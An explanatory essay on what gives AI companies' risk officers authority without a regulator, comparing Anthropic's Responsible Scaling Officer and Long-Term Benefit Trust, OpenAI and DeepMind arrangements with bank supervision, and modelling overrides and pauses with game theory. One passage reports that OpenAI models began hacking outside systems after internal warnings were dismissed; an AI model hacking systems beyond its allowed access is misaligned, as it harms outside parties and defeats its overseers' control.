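# What gives an AI company's risk officer authority when no regulator stands behind the role

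## What a risk officer does, and what a supervisor adds

A risk officer is a senior employee who assesses a company's risks and has some say over whether it takes them. The title "chief risk officer" dates from 1993, when the lender GE Capital gave it to James Lam, and it spread through banks and insurers over the following decade. Developers of advanced AI began creating similar roles in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind assign similar work to committees. All three companies publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for and what it does when it finds them.

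Suppose a company has just finished training a model. Tests suggest that it could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus, and the safeguards need another two months of work. A competitor is about to release something similar. The risk officer wants to wait, but the business side doesn't. A risk officer at a large bank can count on a supervisor, a public authority that examines the company continuously and can order changes. American AI companies have no such supervisor. Any authority their risk officers have comes from the company's own legal documents and promises, or from private parties such as investors, insurers and auditors. It is unclear how much of that authority would remain when a delay costs the company significant money.

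### What the officer needs

The officer needs raw information early. What a model appears able to do depends partly on how hard the testers try to draw it out, and an officer who sees only a summary slide the day before launch can't tell how thorough the testing was. The officer also needs the power to delay or refuse a launch. Many disputes are about timing, such as whether to ship on Thursday or in six weeks when the safeguards are ready, so a right to delay may matter more from day to day than a right to forbid. Finally, the officer needs staff and computing time, because testing competes with training and with paying customers for the same chips.

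A risk officer needs protection from dismissal, which is the easiest need to overlook. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose failure in September 2008 set off the worst of the financial crisis, had a well-regarded chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic. Its executives took on property and buyout risks beyond the firm's own limits, and in 2007 they moved Antoncic to a job in government relations. A chief executive who can reassign the risk officer at will can remove them the first time they veto something important.

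### What bank supervisors supply

After the crisis, regulators wrote most of these needs into rules. The Federal Reserve's 2014 rule requires large bank holding companies to appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The bank must also set the officer's pay in a way consistent with objective judgment. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidelines the same year under which the board or its risk committee approves the hiring, removal and pay of the head of risk. Since 2013, European Union law has barred a bank from removing its head of risk without prior approval from the part of the board that oversees management. The Basel Committee, where supervisors from the main financial centres agree common standards, went further in 2015 by recommending that a bank disclose such a removal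 publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

An AI company could copy nearly all of that into its own policies, but it couldn't copy the examiners. Teams of examiners work year-round at the largest American banks, reading the risk committee's minutes, asking for the officer's memos and talking to staff. A chief executive who overrules the risk officer therefore has to expect that someone with legal powers will find out and ask why. The supervisor can then issue findings that the bank must fix, lower its rating, or restrict its business. Wells Fargo's staff had opened huge numbers of accounts without customers' consent, and in February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it repaired its governance and risk controls. The cap stayed in place until June 2025.

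A bank risk officer's "no" carries weight even when nobody mentions the supervisor, because the chief executive compares the profit on a deal with the chance that an examiner will later side with the officer.

A supervisor strengthens the risk officer only if it is willing to act, and supervisors sometimes fail to act in time. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. In its own review, the Federal Reserve counted 31 unresolved supervisory findings at the time of the failure and faulted its supervisors for being slow to make the bank fix its problems.

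### The nearest equivalents at AI companies

The RSO's powers come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, the company's safety framework. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, gives the RSO six duties: proposing updates to the policy, approving "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy a model, reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy, overseeing its implementation (including whether it gets enough resources), handling reports of possible breaches, and making judgment calls on what the policy means. These duties match three of the officer's four needs fairly well, but the fourth, protection from dismissal, is missing.

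The most important procedure concerns Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains every three to six months how dangerous it believes its models are and why it is carrying on. Internal experts draft the report and other staff criticise it. The CEO and the RSO then jointly make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects a majority of the board. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that competitors impose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

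Anthropic's policy has no rule for what happens if the CEO approves and the RSO refuses. The natural reading is that both must agree, which would make the RSO's refusal a veto. The RSO could even adopt that reading officially, since interpreting the policy is part of the job. But the policy doesn't specify who appoints the RSO, for how long, or who may dismiss them, and a CEO with the power to replace the RSO could end a deadlock without formally overruling anyone. The duty to inform the board and the Trust is little help in a deadlock because it begins only after approval. The RSO could still call a director, and a Risk Report delayed past six months would be visibly late, but both routes depend more on the RSO's nerve and standing than on any procedure.

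Refusing to sign a Risk Report would not necessarily stop a launch either, because the reports follow a schedule and don't accompany each release. For a single launch, the RSO has to rely on the duty to approve relevant decisions, and Anthropic doesn't define "relevant".

The RSO's only power to act alone is apparently to decide that a Risk Report's redactions meet the threshold for external review. Anthropic must commission a review when the report covers models that can automate AI research to a degree the company defines, and the public version leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. The CEO, the board and the Trust can each make the same judgment about redactions. The power is narrow, because the review doesn't change who makes the launch decision.

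The officer's authority also depends on who holds the post. In October 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who took over from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. A co-founder is hard to push aside, which may protect the role better than a clause would, but that informal standing does not pass to the next holder. Kaplan was also helping to run the research programme he was checking, and the Basel Committee advises banks against combining those jobs.

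On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). A joint-approval rule is easy to follow when the chief executive wants the pause, so this example gives outsiders little evidence of what would happen if only the risk officer wanted one.

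OpenAI's arrangement is more openly advisory. Its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, gives the work to a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, which reviews test results and recommends safeguards. In the April 2025 version, the company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership may also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a launch by withholding its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions. OpenAI's rule is weaker than Anthropic's on paper, but it does make clear that leadership prevails over the group in a disagreement.

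Google DeepMind spreads the job over several internal councils. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Their members are largely the company's own leaders. A council can be harder to dismiss than one person, but outsiders may have more trouble telling whether any member objected.

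### What the law requires in December 2026

Federal arrangements in the United States are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on frontier models. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it calls for internal controls, an internal team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the internal team should be "empowered", but its account of the White House statement lists no powers.

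Banks layer their controls in much the same way, but a supervisor also oversees them. President Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start", as Basu noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

The federal government does some testing that resembles examination. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that it can test what the models are capable of. But CAISI tests under agreements with the companies, and it examines their models, not how they make decisions. A separate federal framework for vetting advanced models is also voluntary. The White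 House declared it complete in August but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that there were no plans to publish it. A risk officer can hardly cite the framework in an argument if colleagues, journalists and courts cannot read it.

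The states have gone further. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, and it extends protection for whistleblowers, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Under the bill's official digest, carried by CalMatters, a large developer must "implement" its framework as well as write and publish it, so a risk officer can tell a chief executive that departing from the published framework breaks the law. The state's Attorney General enforces the statute through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

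New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in its final form on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to implement, publish and adhere to their own frameworks, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The law's novelty is an office with rulemaking power inside the state's Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), which already supervises banks and insurers. Developers will file disclosure statements, renew them every two years and pay fees that fund the office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Fees from supervised firms also fund bank supervisors, so New York has the beginnings of a supervisor. It doesn't yet have bank-style examinations, and legislators removed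 an early requirement that developers hire third-party auditors.

The European Union comes closest. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to give a member of executive management, such as a chief risk officer, the job of monitoring severe risks. That person may not also run research or product development. From August 2026, the Act gives the European Commission a supervisor's powers to give orders. It can demand documents, evaluate models, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But the Commission has no examiners stationed inside the companies and no say when a company replaces its risk officer.

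Publication isn't enough, because a company that must publish its framework still writes it, and if the company lowers a standard, the law then holds it to the lower one. Readers see the company's conclusion but usually not the argument that preceded it, so an officer's objection can disappear between the draft and the public version. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI raised a related concern that Anthropic's new Risk Reports add transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting. Readers also can't order a delay. At most they can complain, sue or take their business elsewhere, generally after the model is released.

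Some companies are trying something closer to examination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, and proposed that legislation include them. They resemble the examiners who work inside banks. For now, they work there at Anthropic's invitation, and the company decides what to do about their findings.

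### Five levers and four tests

A lever here means a source of authority that lets the risk officer change a decision the business side would otherwise make. Without a supervisor, five main levers might be available.

- Veto rights in the charter: the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document, gives a particular body or class of shares the right to block a decision or to replace the directors who made it.
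- A reporting line to an independent board or trust: the officer can take a disagreement past the chief executive to people who don't profit from the launch.
- Public commitments tied to capability thresholds: the company announces in advance that a certain level of dangerous ability in a model will trigger stronger safeguards or a halt.
- Conditions from investors and insurers: someone who supplies money or insurance cover makes it depend on how the company handles risk.
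- Outside auditors: an external organisation examines the company's safety claims and publishes or reports what it finds.

Each of these can look impressive in a policy document and have no effect in the week before a launch. Its value depends on how well it withstands an override, meaning a decision by management, the board or the owners to go ahead against the judgment of the officer or guardian body, or to take away their power. Four questions help predict this, and the RSO's joint approval is a convenient case for testing them.

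The RSO can withhold approval without asking anyone, which is a real strength. By contrast, in April Anthropic (2026) gave the Trust the right to request an external review of any Risk Report, so an RSO who wanted such a review would first have to persuade the trustees.

The CEO and the RSO propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust, whose consent is not required. Changes need no supermajority or waiting period, and Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, dropping its commitment to hold back regardless of what competitors do, and issued four more versions by 8 July. An Anthropic employee's personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, even though readers easily got the impression that it had bound itself.

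Employees may not learn that their company has overridden its risk officer. At least 200 Anthropic employees see each Risk Report without redactions, so a weak argument would have many readers, but they would not necessarily see that the RSO had objected to it. At OpenAI, executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times investigation that Basu summarised. The public learned this from the newspaper, but a supervisor with a bank examiner's powers could have asked for the warnings at the time.

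Wells Fargo spent more than seven years under its growth cap. An AI company that overrode its risk officer and ignored its own framework in California would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small next to the revenue from a leading model. The override would probably do more harm through resignations, angry customers and a weaker position in a later lawsuit. That harm is hard to estimate in advance, and a chief executive with a launch date to meet can easily come to believe it will be small.

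## Why a company keeps or breaks a promise to slow down

### The right to decide and control over the decision

The person with the right to make a decision doesn't always control it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) called the right "formal authority" and the control "real authority", and traced the gap to information. In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects whose payoffs neither knows at first, and each can work to find out. If the boss learns the payoffs, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate learns them, he has real authority without the formal right, because the boss approves whatever he proposes rather than risk a much worse project chosen without that information.

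A risk officer's authority depends partly on who knows more about the model. An officer who ran the tests knows more than the chief executive about what a model can do, and a chief executive who can't judge the results may defer to the officer. But at a launch, the officer is often asked to approve a release proposed by the team that built the model. That team knows the model best, and an officer with no time to check will probably sign.

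Aghion and Tirole showed that urgency makes this worse. In one version of their model, the boss can keep investigating after a proposal arrives, but only by delaying a product with a limited life. The shorter that life, the sooner she stops checking and approves. An AI model that competitors will overtake within months is such a product. Aghion and Tirole also found that when interests differ enough, a subordinate tells less to a boss who can overrule him, since a better-informed boss is more likely to do so. A product team that fears a veto has the same reason to withhold awkward test results from the officer.

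When the chief executive understands the results and still wants to launch, the risk officer's authority depends on whether management can take it back. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, assumed that it always can. A boss can overturn any subordinate's decision, so delegation inside an organisation is only a promise, which lasts as long as keeping it is worth more to the boss than breaking it. Aghion and Tirole allowed for firmer authority, in which a contract or corporate charter gives someone the right to make particular decisions. An AI company's internal safety policy looks more like the promise that Baker and colleagues described.

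### What makes a promise binding

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so proves nothing, but he could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying even one dollar more would then cost him $21,001, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who can see the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

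But Schelling pointed out that the seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet. He concluded that most contractual commitments only "shift the locus and personnel of the negotiation", in the hope that the new people will be harder to reach or have less reason to give way.

Economists use the word "hostage" for something valuable that one party puts at risk to reassure another. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to business relationships. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, explained that a hostage works only if it is worth more to the person who posts it than that person would gain by breaking trust. Raub's example is an employee who buys a house near a new job. The employer can then pay for training with less fear that the employee will leave, because leaving would mean moving again.

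An AI company that promises to slow down risks its reputation and the loyalty of staff who joined because of the promise. But if its own board can amend the promise, the company has in effect made it to itself and can release itself from it. It may not even have to break its word openly. Schelling observed that a negotiator who wants to retreat looks for a way to reinterpret the original commitment so that the retreat seems consistent with it, and a company can do this by issuing a new version of its safety policy.

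### When an override pays

A simple model puts these ideas together. A company overrides its risk officer when

G × T > p × L + R

G is the monthly gain from releasing now, and T is the number of months of delay the officer wants. The chance that someone detects and punishes an override is p, and L is the loss from that punishment. R is the loss from reputational damage and staff departures, which follows whether or not that happens. The figures below are invented. In every row, T is 2 and R is $0.4 billion.

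| Monthly gain (G) | Chance of punishment (p) | Loss if punished (L) | Gain from overriding | Cost of overriding | Officer's veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3bn | 0.2 | $2bn | $0.6bn | $0.8bn | holds |
| $3bn | 0.2 | $2bn | $6bn | $0.8bn | fails |
| $3bn | 0.9 | $7bn | $6bn | $6.7bn | holds |

If delay costs $0.3 billion a month, the officer could ask for more than two and a half months before an override became profitable. At $3 billion a month and the same penalties, the veto holds for only about eight days of delay. Raising the probability of punishment, p, isn't enough by itself, because even certain punishment would bring the cost of an override to only $2.4 billion. Raising the penalty, L, by itself would require a penalty above $28 billion. The veto holds in the third row because p and L rise together, but a third month of delay would make an override profitable again.

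In the model, a promise is also weak when the people who gain from changing it can change it. Suppose the company in the top row lawfully rewrites its policy before the launch. It has broken no rule, so p × L drops out and only the $0.4 billion in R remains. The $0.6 billion gain is larger than that, so amending the policy defeats a veto that would have held against an open breach.

Aghion and Tirole described a boss who delegates a decision but can reverse it by accepting a fixed loss. She lets the subordinate's choice stand when little depends on it and overrules him when the stakes exceed that loss. A long record of respected vetoes on small matters is therefore poor evidence that a company would respect a veto on a launch worth billions. A low count of overrides can also mislead, since they noted that people often don't make a proposal they expect to be rejected. A risk officer who expects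 to be overruled on a long delay may ask for two weeks when the tests call for two months.

These measures affect different terms. Outside auditors and a reporting line to an independent board both raise p. The board can also raise L if it is willing to dismiss the chief executive. Investors can raise L by withdrawing money, and insurers by withdrawing cover, although investors also receive part of G. A public commitment mainly raises R, because customers and staff can see when the company breaks it. It may also shorten T, if announcing a capability threshold a year ahead gives engineers time to build the safeguards.

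The expected penalty for breaking a promise is the chance of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss, so an auditor whose findings carry no penalty adds little beyond embarrassment. A bank supervisor increases both the chance of being caught and the loss. A company with revenue of $3 billion a month would earn California's maximum penalty for a violation, $1 million, in about a quarter of an hour.

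The officer can still win by persuasion. G should be net of whatever the company would lose if the launch went badly, so an officer with convincing test results can lower the chief executive's estimate of G. This works only for harm the company would bear, and most of the damage from a pandemic would fall on other people.

### Who can amend the charter

A veto in the charter takes the decision away from the chief executive. If the charter requires a guardian body's consent, management can lawfully get past a refusal only by persuading the body's members, replacing them or having the charter amended. The veto's strength then depends on whether the people who can replace members or amend the charter would gain from an override. Shareholders, who usually have a vote on charter changes, would share in that gain, while trustees who own no shares would not.

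But having nothing to gain from a launch doesn't give a trustee a reason to stop it. Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) sets out the standard criticism. Benefit to society is too open-ended a goal for a company to reward its guardians for pursuing it, so critics expect them to give way when the company needs to raise money. If a trustee also loses nothing by approving a risky launch, as may happen, the use of the veto depends heavily on the trustee's own convictions.

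A slow amendment process helps a company keep a promise to delay a launch, even when everyone with a vote favours launching. If amending the charter takes three months, an amendment can't prevent a two-month delay. A company that can amend its safety policy on the day of a launch doesn't have this protection. Schelling describes a buyer whose position is strong for a similar reason: he can't exceed the limit his directors set, and they can't meet again for several months.

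### Two companies that would each pause if the other did

So far G has been a fixed number, but it depends on what competitors do. If a rival is also pausing, customers have no better product to switch to, and waiting might cost $0.3 billion a month. If the rival releases, waiting might cost $3 billion a month. An officer with the same powers would therefore be able to keep the pause in place in the first case but not in the second.

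Suppose that companies A and B each decide whether to pause or release. The payoffs below are again invented, with A's first.

| | B pauses | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A releases** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by matching what it expects B to do. If B pauses, A gets 4 by pausing and 3 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 by pausing and 2 by releasing. The same is true for B, so it is stable for both to pause or for both to release, even though both companies prefer the pause. Game theorists call this an assurance game. With these payoffs, A should pause only if it thinks the chance that B will pause is above two-thirds. That threshold is harder to reach with more competitors. If A has four rivals, each 90% likely to pause, and a single release would spoil the pause for everyone, the chance that all four pause is about 66%, just below the threshold.

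A promise can help a lot in this game. If A could pause first, in a way that B could see and A couldn't reverse, B's best response would be to pause too.

If releasing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, with the other payoffs unchanged, each company would do better by releasing, whatever the other did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a unilateral pause gives the other company the lead. Getting both to pause would require a penalty greater than 1 for releasing alone, which is Raub's condition for a hostage.

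Much of the argument about unilateral pauses depends on which of these games the companies are in, and outsiders can't easily tell. A company that would pause if its competitors did has good reason to say so, but a company that would secretly prefer to release alone can say the same thing and lose nothing by it. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising restraint regardless of what its competitors did. That decision would make sense in either game if Anthropic doubted that the others would follow.

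Repetition may help companies keep a promise to pause, because they release models repeatedly and can answer a broken pause by breaking the next one. Raub noted that the prospect of later retaliation doesn't deter cheating when a single chance to cheat is attractive enough. A release that might bring a lasting lead would be such a chance. A pause is also hard to verify from outside, since a company can hold back a release while still training the next model.

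### Amoral drift

The people whose reactions make up G and R can change as a company grows. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, predicts that this change will favour profit in AI companies, even where the founders designed the company to resist it.

The term "amoral drift" comes from Hart and Zingales's *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), where it applies to publicly traded companies. Suppose a bidder offers shareholders a high price and plans to raise profits by polluting more. Many of them may dislike the plan, but each knows that one small holding won't decide the outcome, so they sell. Boards that want to stay in control anticipate such bids and choose the more profitable, dirtier strategy themselves.

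OpenAI and Anthropic shielded their boards from shareholders, but the Harvard chapter argues that the stronger pressure came from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits. An ordinary shareholder has few ways to hurt the company, while its engineers or cloud provider can stop it from functioning. A sale of OpenAI employees' shares in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said its work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days.

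If the chapter is right, the override model overstates the risk officer's authority. It treats staff departures as a drawback of going ahead, but staff with valuable shares might leave because of the delay.

The evidence for that is thin, and the chapter's account of what happened at OpenAI is admittedly speculative. Even with no shares at stake, employees surprised by Altman's dismissal might have revolted out of loyalty to him or because they thought the board was wrong. Employees can also favor caution. According to the chapter, those paid only a salary are likely to prefer safer strategies. People who joined a company for its mission may also resign over a reckless launch.

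Foundation-owned companies are evidence against the claim that drift is inevitable. They are more common in Europe than in the United States, and the research the chapter reviews found them reasonably profitable and suggested that they can preserve a founder's purpose. That research is limited, though, and few such companies have had to raise as much money as AI development requires.

Hart and Zingales also gave reasons to doubt that owners always want profit. In their model, people put some weight on social harm when they feel responsible for a decision. Suppose a dirty strategy earns 10 and does 12 of harm to others, while a clean one earns 7 and does none. An owner voting on the choice prefers the clean strategy if they give harm more than a quarter of the weight they give profit. Shareholders might therefore vote for a pause that they would never push for by buying or selling shares.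 *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), by the same economists, observed that shareholders were sometimes pushing companies to act in ways that might reduce market value.

According to the trade publication Governance Intelligence, Fried and Reiter argue that critics have paid too little attention to the opposite of drift, the risk that guardians will use their powers at investors' expense.

The pressure to drift doesn't seem to make drift inevitable. It should be strongest in a company that needs new capital, pays scarce staff in shares and depends on one supplier for computing, so changing how the company pays people might weaken it. The Harvard chapter discusses share awards that shrink if the company misses safety goals. But someone has to measure safety, and awards typically pay out after three years, while some of the harm might appear much later.

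It also discusses debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Conversion would dilute everyone else's holdings, so the owners would lose part of their stake if that happened. The money raised could pay staff and suppliers in cash, leaving fewer of them with a stake in a fast launch. Finding enough investors willing to lend on those terms would be difficult. OpenAI defended its move towards a conventional for-profit structure by arguing that donations and capped returns could not cover the cost of advanced AI.

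## What charters, trusts and board committees allow on paper

Ordinary shareholders no longer choose most of the directors at Anthropic or OpenAI. A trust elects the majority of Anthropic's board, and a nonprofit foundation appoints all of OpenAI's. Directors can overrule a chief executive who wants to launch, so a risk officer who has lost the argument inside the company would naturally turn to them. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who can say no when safety and commerce conflict. That depends on who can replace directors and who can change the rules for replacing them.

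### How Anthropic divides its votes

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had closed its sale of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. The company now has five classes of share. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company files before selling shares to the public, set them out in October. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, found the same division of power in the final prospectus.

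| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others, including the founders | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
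| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |

The general vote covers ordinary shareholder business, including the three board seats that the Trust doesn't fill. Class F gives the founders a majority of that vote, and issuing more shares can't dilute it. If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

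Each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. They would therefore gain a lot from a profitable launch, although each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

The two biggest outside holders named in the prospectus have no such vote. Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner, and both hold Class N. The seven companies that bought shares privately alongside the public sale, among them Nvidia and Microsoft, also received Class N. A supplier with these shares can't vote against a pause it dislikes, but it still has its supply and financing contracts. The Harvard chapter on amoral drift attributed much of a supplier's leverage to such contracts.

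*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the members of the founders' company, who include Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Sam McCandlish, his predecessor in that role. Kaplan is therefore one of seven people who decide how to cast the largest block of votes at Anthropic. No general vote decides whether to release a model, so his membership adds more to his standing than to his power.

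### What the Trust can do about a launch

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was originally set to choose one of the company's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Since February 2026, it has had the right to elect four of seven.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. Its power to stop them is mostly indirect. Under the S-1, as Popular AI summarises it, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, but they choose and advise the people who oversee those making such decisions.

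Suppose the RSO thinks that next week's launch is unsafe and the chief executive disagrees. The RSO tells the trustees, who ask the four directors they elected to call a board meeting and order a delay. If all four agree, they outvote the other three. If they refuse, the trustees can remove them, but the launch would probably happen before the trustees found replacements willing to join the board of a trillion-dollar company at short notice and overrule its chief executive at their first meeting.

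A four-to-three majority also exists only while every seat is filled. In the S-1, the Trust's directors are a majority of the "authorized" members, a count that includes vacant seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the charter in force before the listing, pointed out that one of the Trust's four directors had resigned in May and that the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors on each side, and under that charter the chief executive could break a tie if he had no conflict of interest in the vote. So for more than four months, the Trust's directors could not have forced a delay on the other three. The trustees may also be unable to fill all four seats by themselves, because Zinner notes that one of the seats requires an additional approval.

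The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, for renewable one-year terms. One of the five seats was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Before filling a seat, the trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Most listed companies need independent directors on that committee, but the Trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from the rule. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The notice requirement gives management a chance to lobby before a trustee takes office, though it doesn't give the committee a veto.

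The trustees have no obvious financial reason to favour a launch. When it announced Ben Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) stated that they hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. It is less clear whether they could judge a dispute about a model. Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve. Of the other three, one runs a global health organisation, one runs a national security think tank and one teaches physics at Harvard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the Trust looks like a body for good governance and not one for AI safety. If so, the trustees will depend on whoever explains the test results to them, and by Aghion and Tirole's argument that person has much of the real authority. That person could as easily be the chief executive as the RSO.

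The charter entitled the Trust to early notice of certain major actions. The two examples loops gives are transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares, neither of which covers an ordinary product launch.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust elected Narasimhan and, loops infers, Liddell too. The committee is Anthropic's closest equivalent to the risk committee that hears from a bank's chief risk officer, and Narasimhan comes from an industry used to holding back products until it has evidence that they are safe. However, the Reuters report lists no power for the committee to stop a release, and its members hold only two of the board's seven votes.

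### The one decision that needs the Trust's consent

The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the trustees a direct vote only when a Risk Report relies heavily on the risks that competitors impose anyway. The rule is aimed at an argument that any company in a race can make about almost any model, which is that holding back costs money and protects nobody if a rival will soon release something equally dangerous. The argument is sometimes correct, but the rival can reason in the same way, and managers are poorly placed to judge it when their company's revenue depends on the answer. The trustees hold no shares, so they are a sensible choice for a second opinion.

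A company can avoid the vote by resting its case on something other than competitors. If a report finds the safeguards adequate and mentions competitors only as a further consideration, readers could disagree about whether it "relies heavily" on competitors. Interpreting the policy is one of the RSO's duties, so an officer who doubted the safeguards could rule that the case did depend on competitors, which would send the decision to the trustees. This looks like the closest thing the RSO has to a formal right of appeal. But the chief executive might dispute the ruling, and the RSO could use this route only for a Risk Report, which may not coincide with a launch.

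The bigger weakness is that Anthropic put the approval rule in the policy, which the board can amend without the trustees' consent, rather than in its charter, where removing the rule would require a formal amendment. If the board deleted the rule, the trustees could respond by replacing directors, but that is a slow and drastic way to defend a procedural right.

### Who can take the Trust's power away

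Published accounts give different answers to this, largely because they describe different dates.

Anthropic designed the Trust as an experiment and let shareholders change it and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agreed. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the company's description of these "failsafe" provisions. AI Lab Watch obtained the then-current charter from the State of Delaware and found the voting thresholds in it. The required majority rose after the Trust gained control of the board. Longterm Wiki puts the final threshold at 85% of voting power, with an alternative route that began with the holders of 75% of the founders' voting common stock.

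In June 2026, Fortune reported on a paper by Fried and Reiter that compares Anthropic and OpenAI. It described the investors' ability to end Anthropic's Trust by supermajority as the key difference between the two companies. Fried and Reiter thought Anthropic's model was better because they worry that guardians will misuse their powers at investors' expense. A risk officer would see the investors' power to end the Trust as a way to get rid of an inconvenient guardian.

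By September 2026 the charter had changed, and Loops found no clause in the new version that let other shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. Loops inferred that any means of dissolving the Trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, a separate document.

The listing again changed who can overrule the Trust. Until then, an investor supermajority probably could. Now the founders and employees together can, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1. That would explain why Anthropic created Class E, a share with no economic value that votes only on a few specified protections. It also fits the general vote, in which outside investors hold less than half the votes and can't pass anything the founders oppose.

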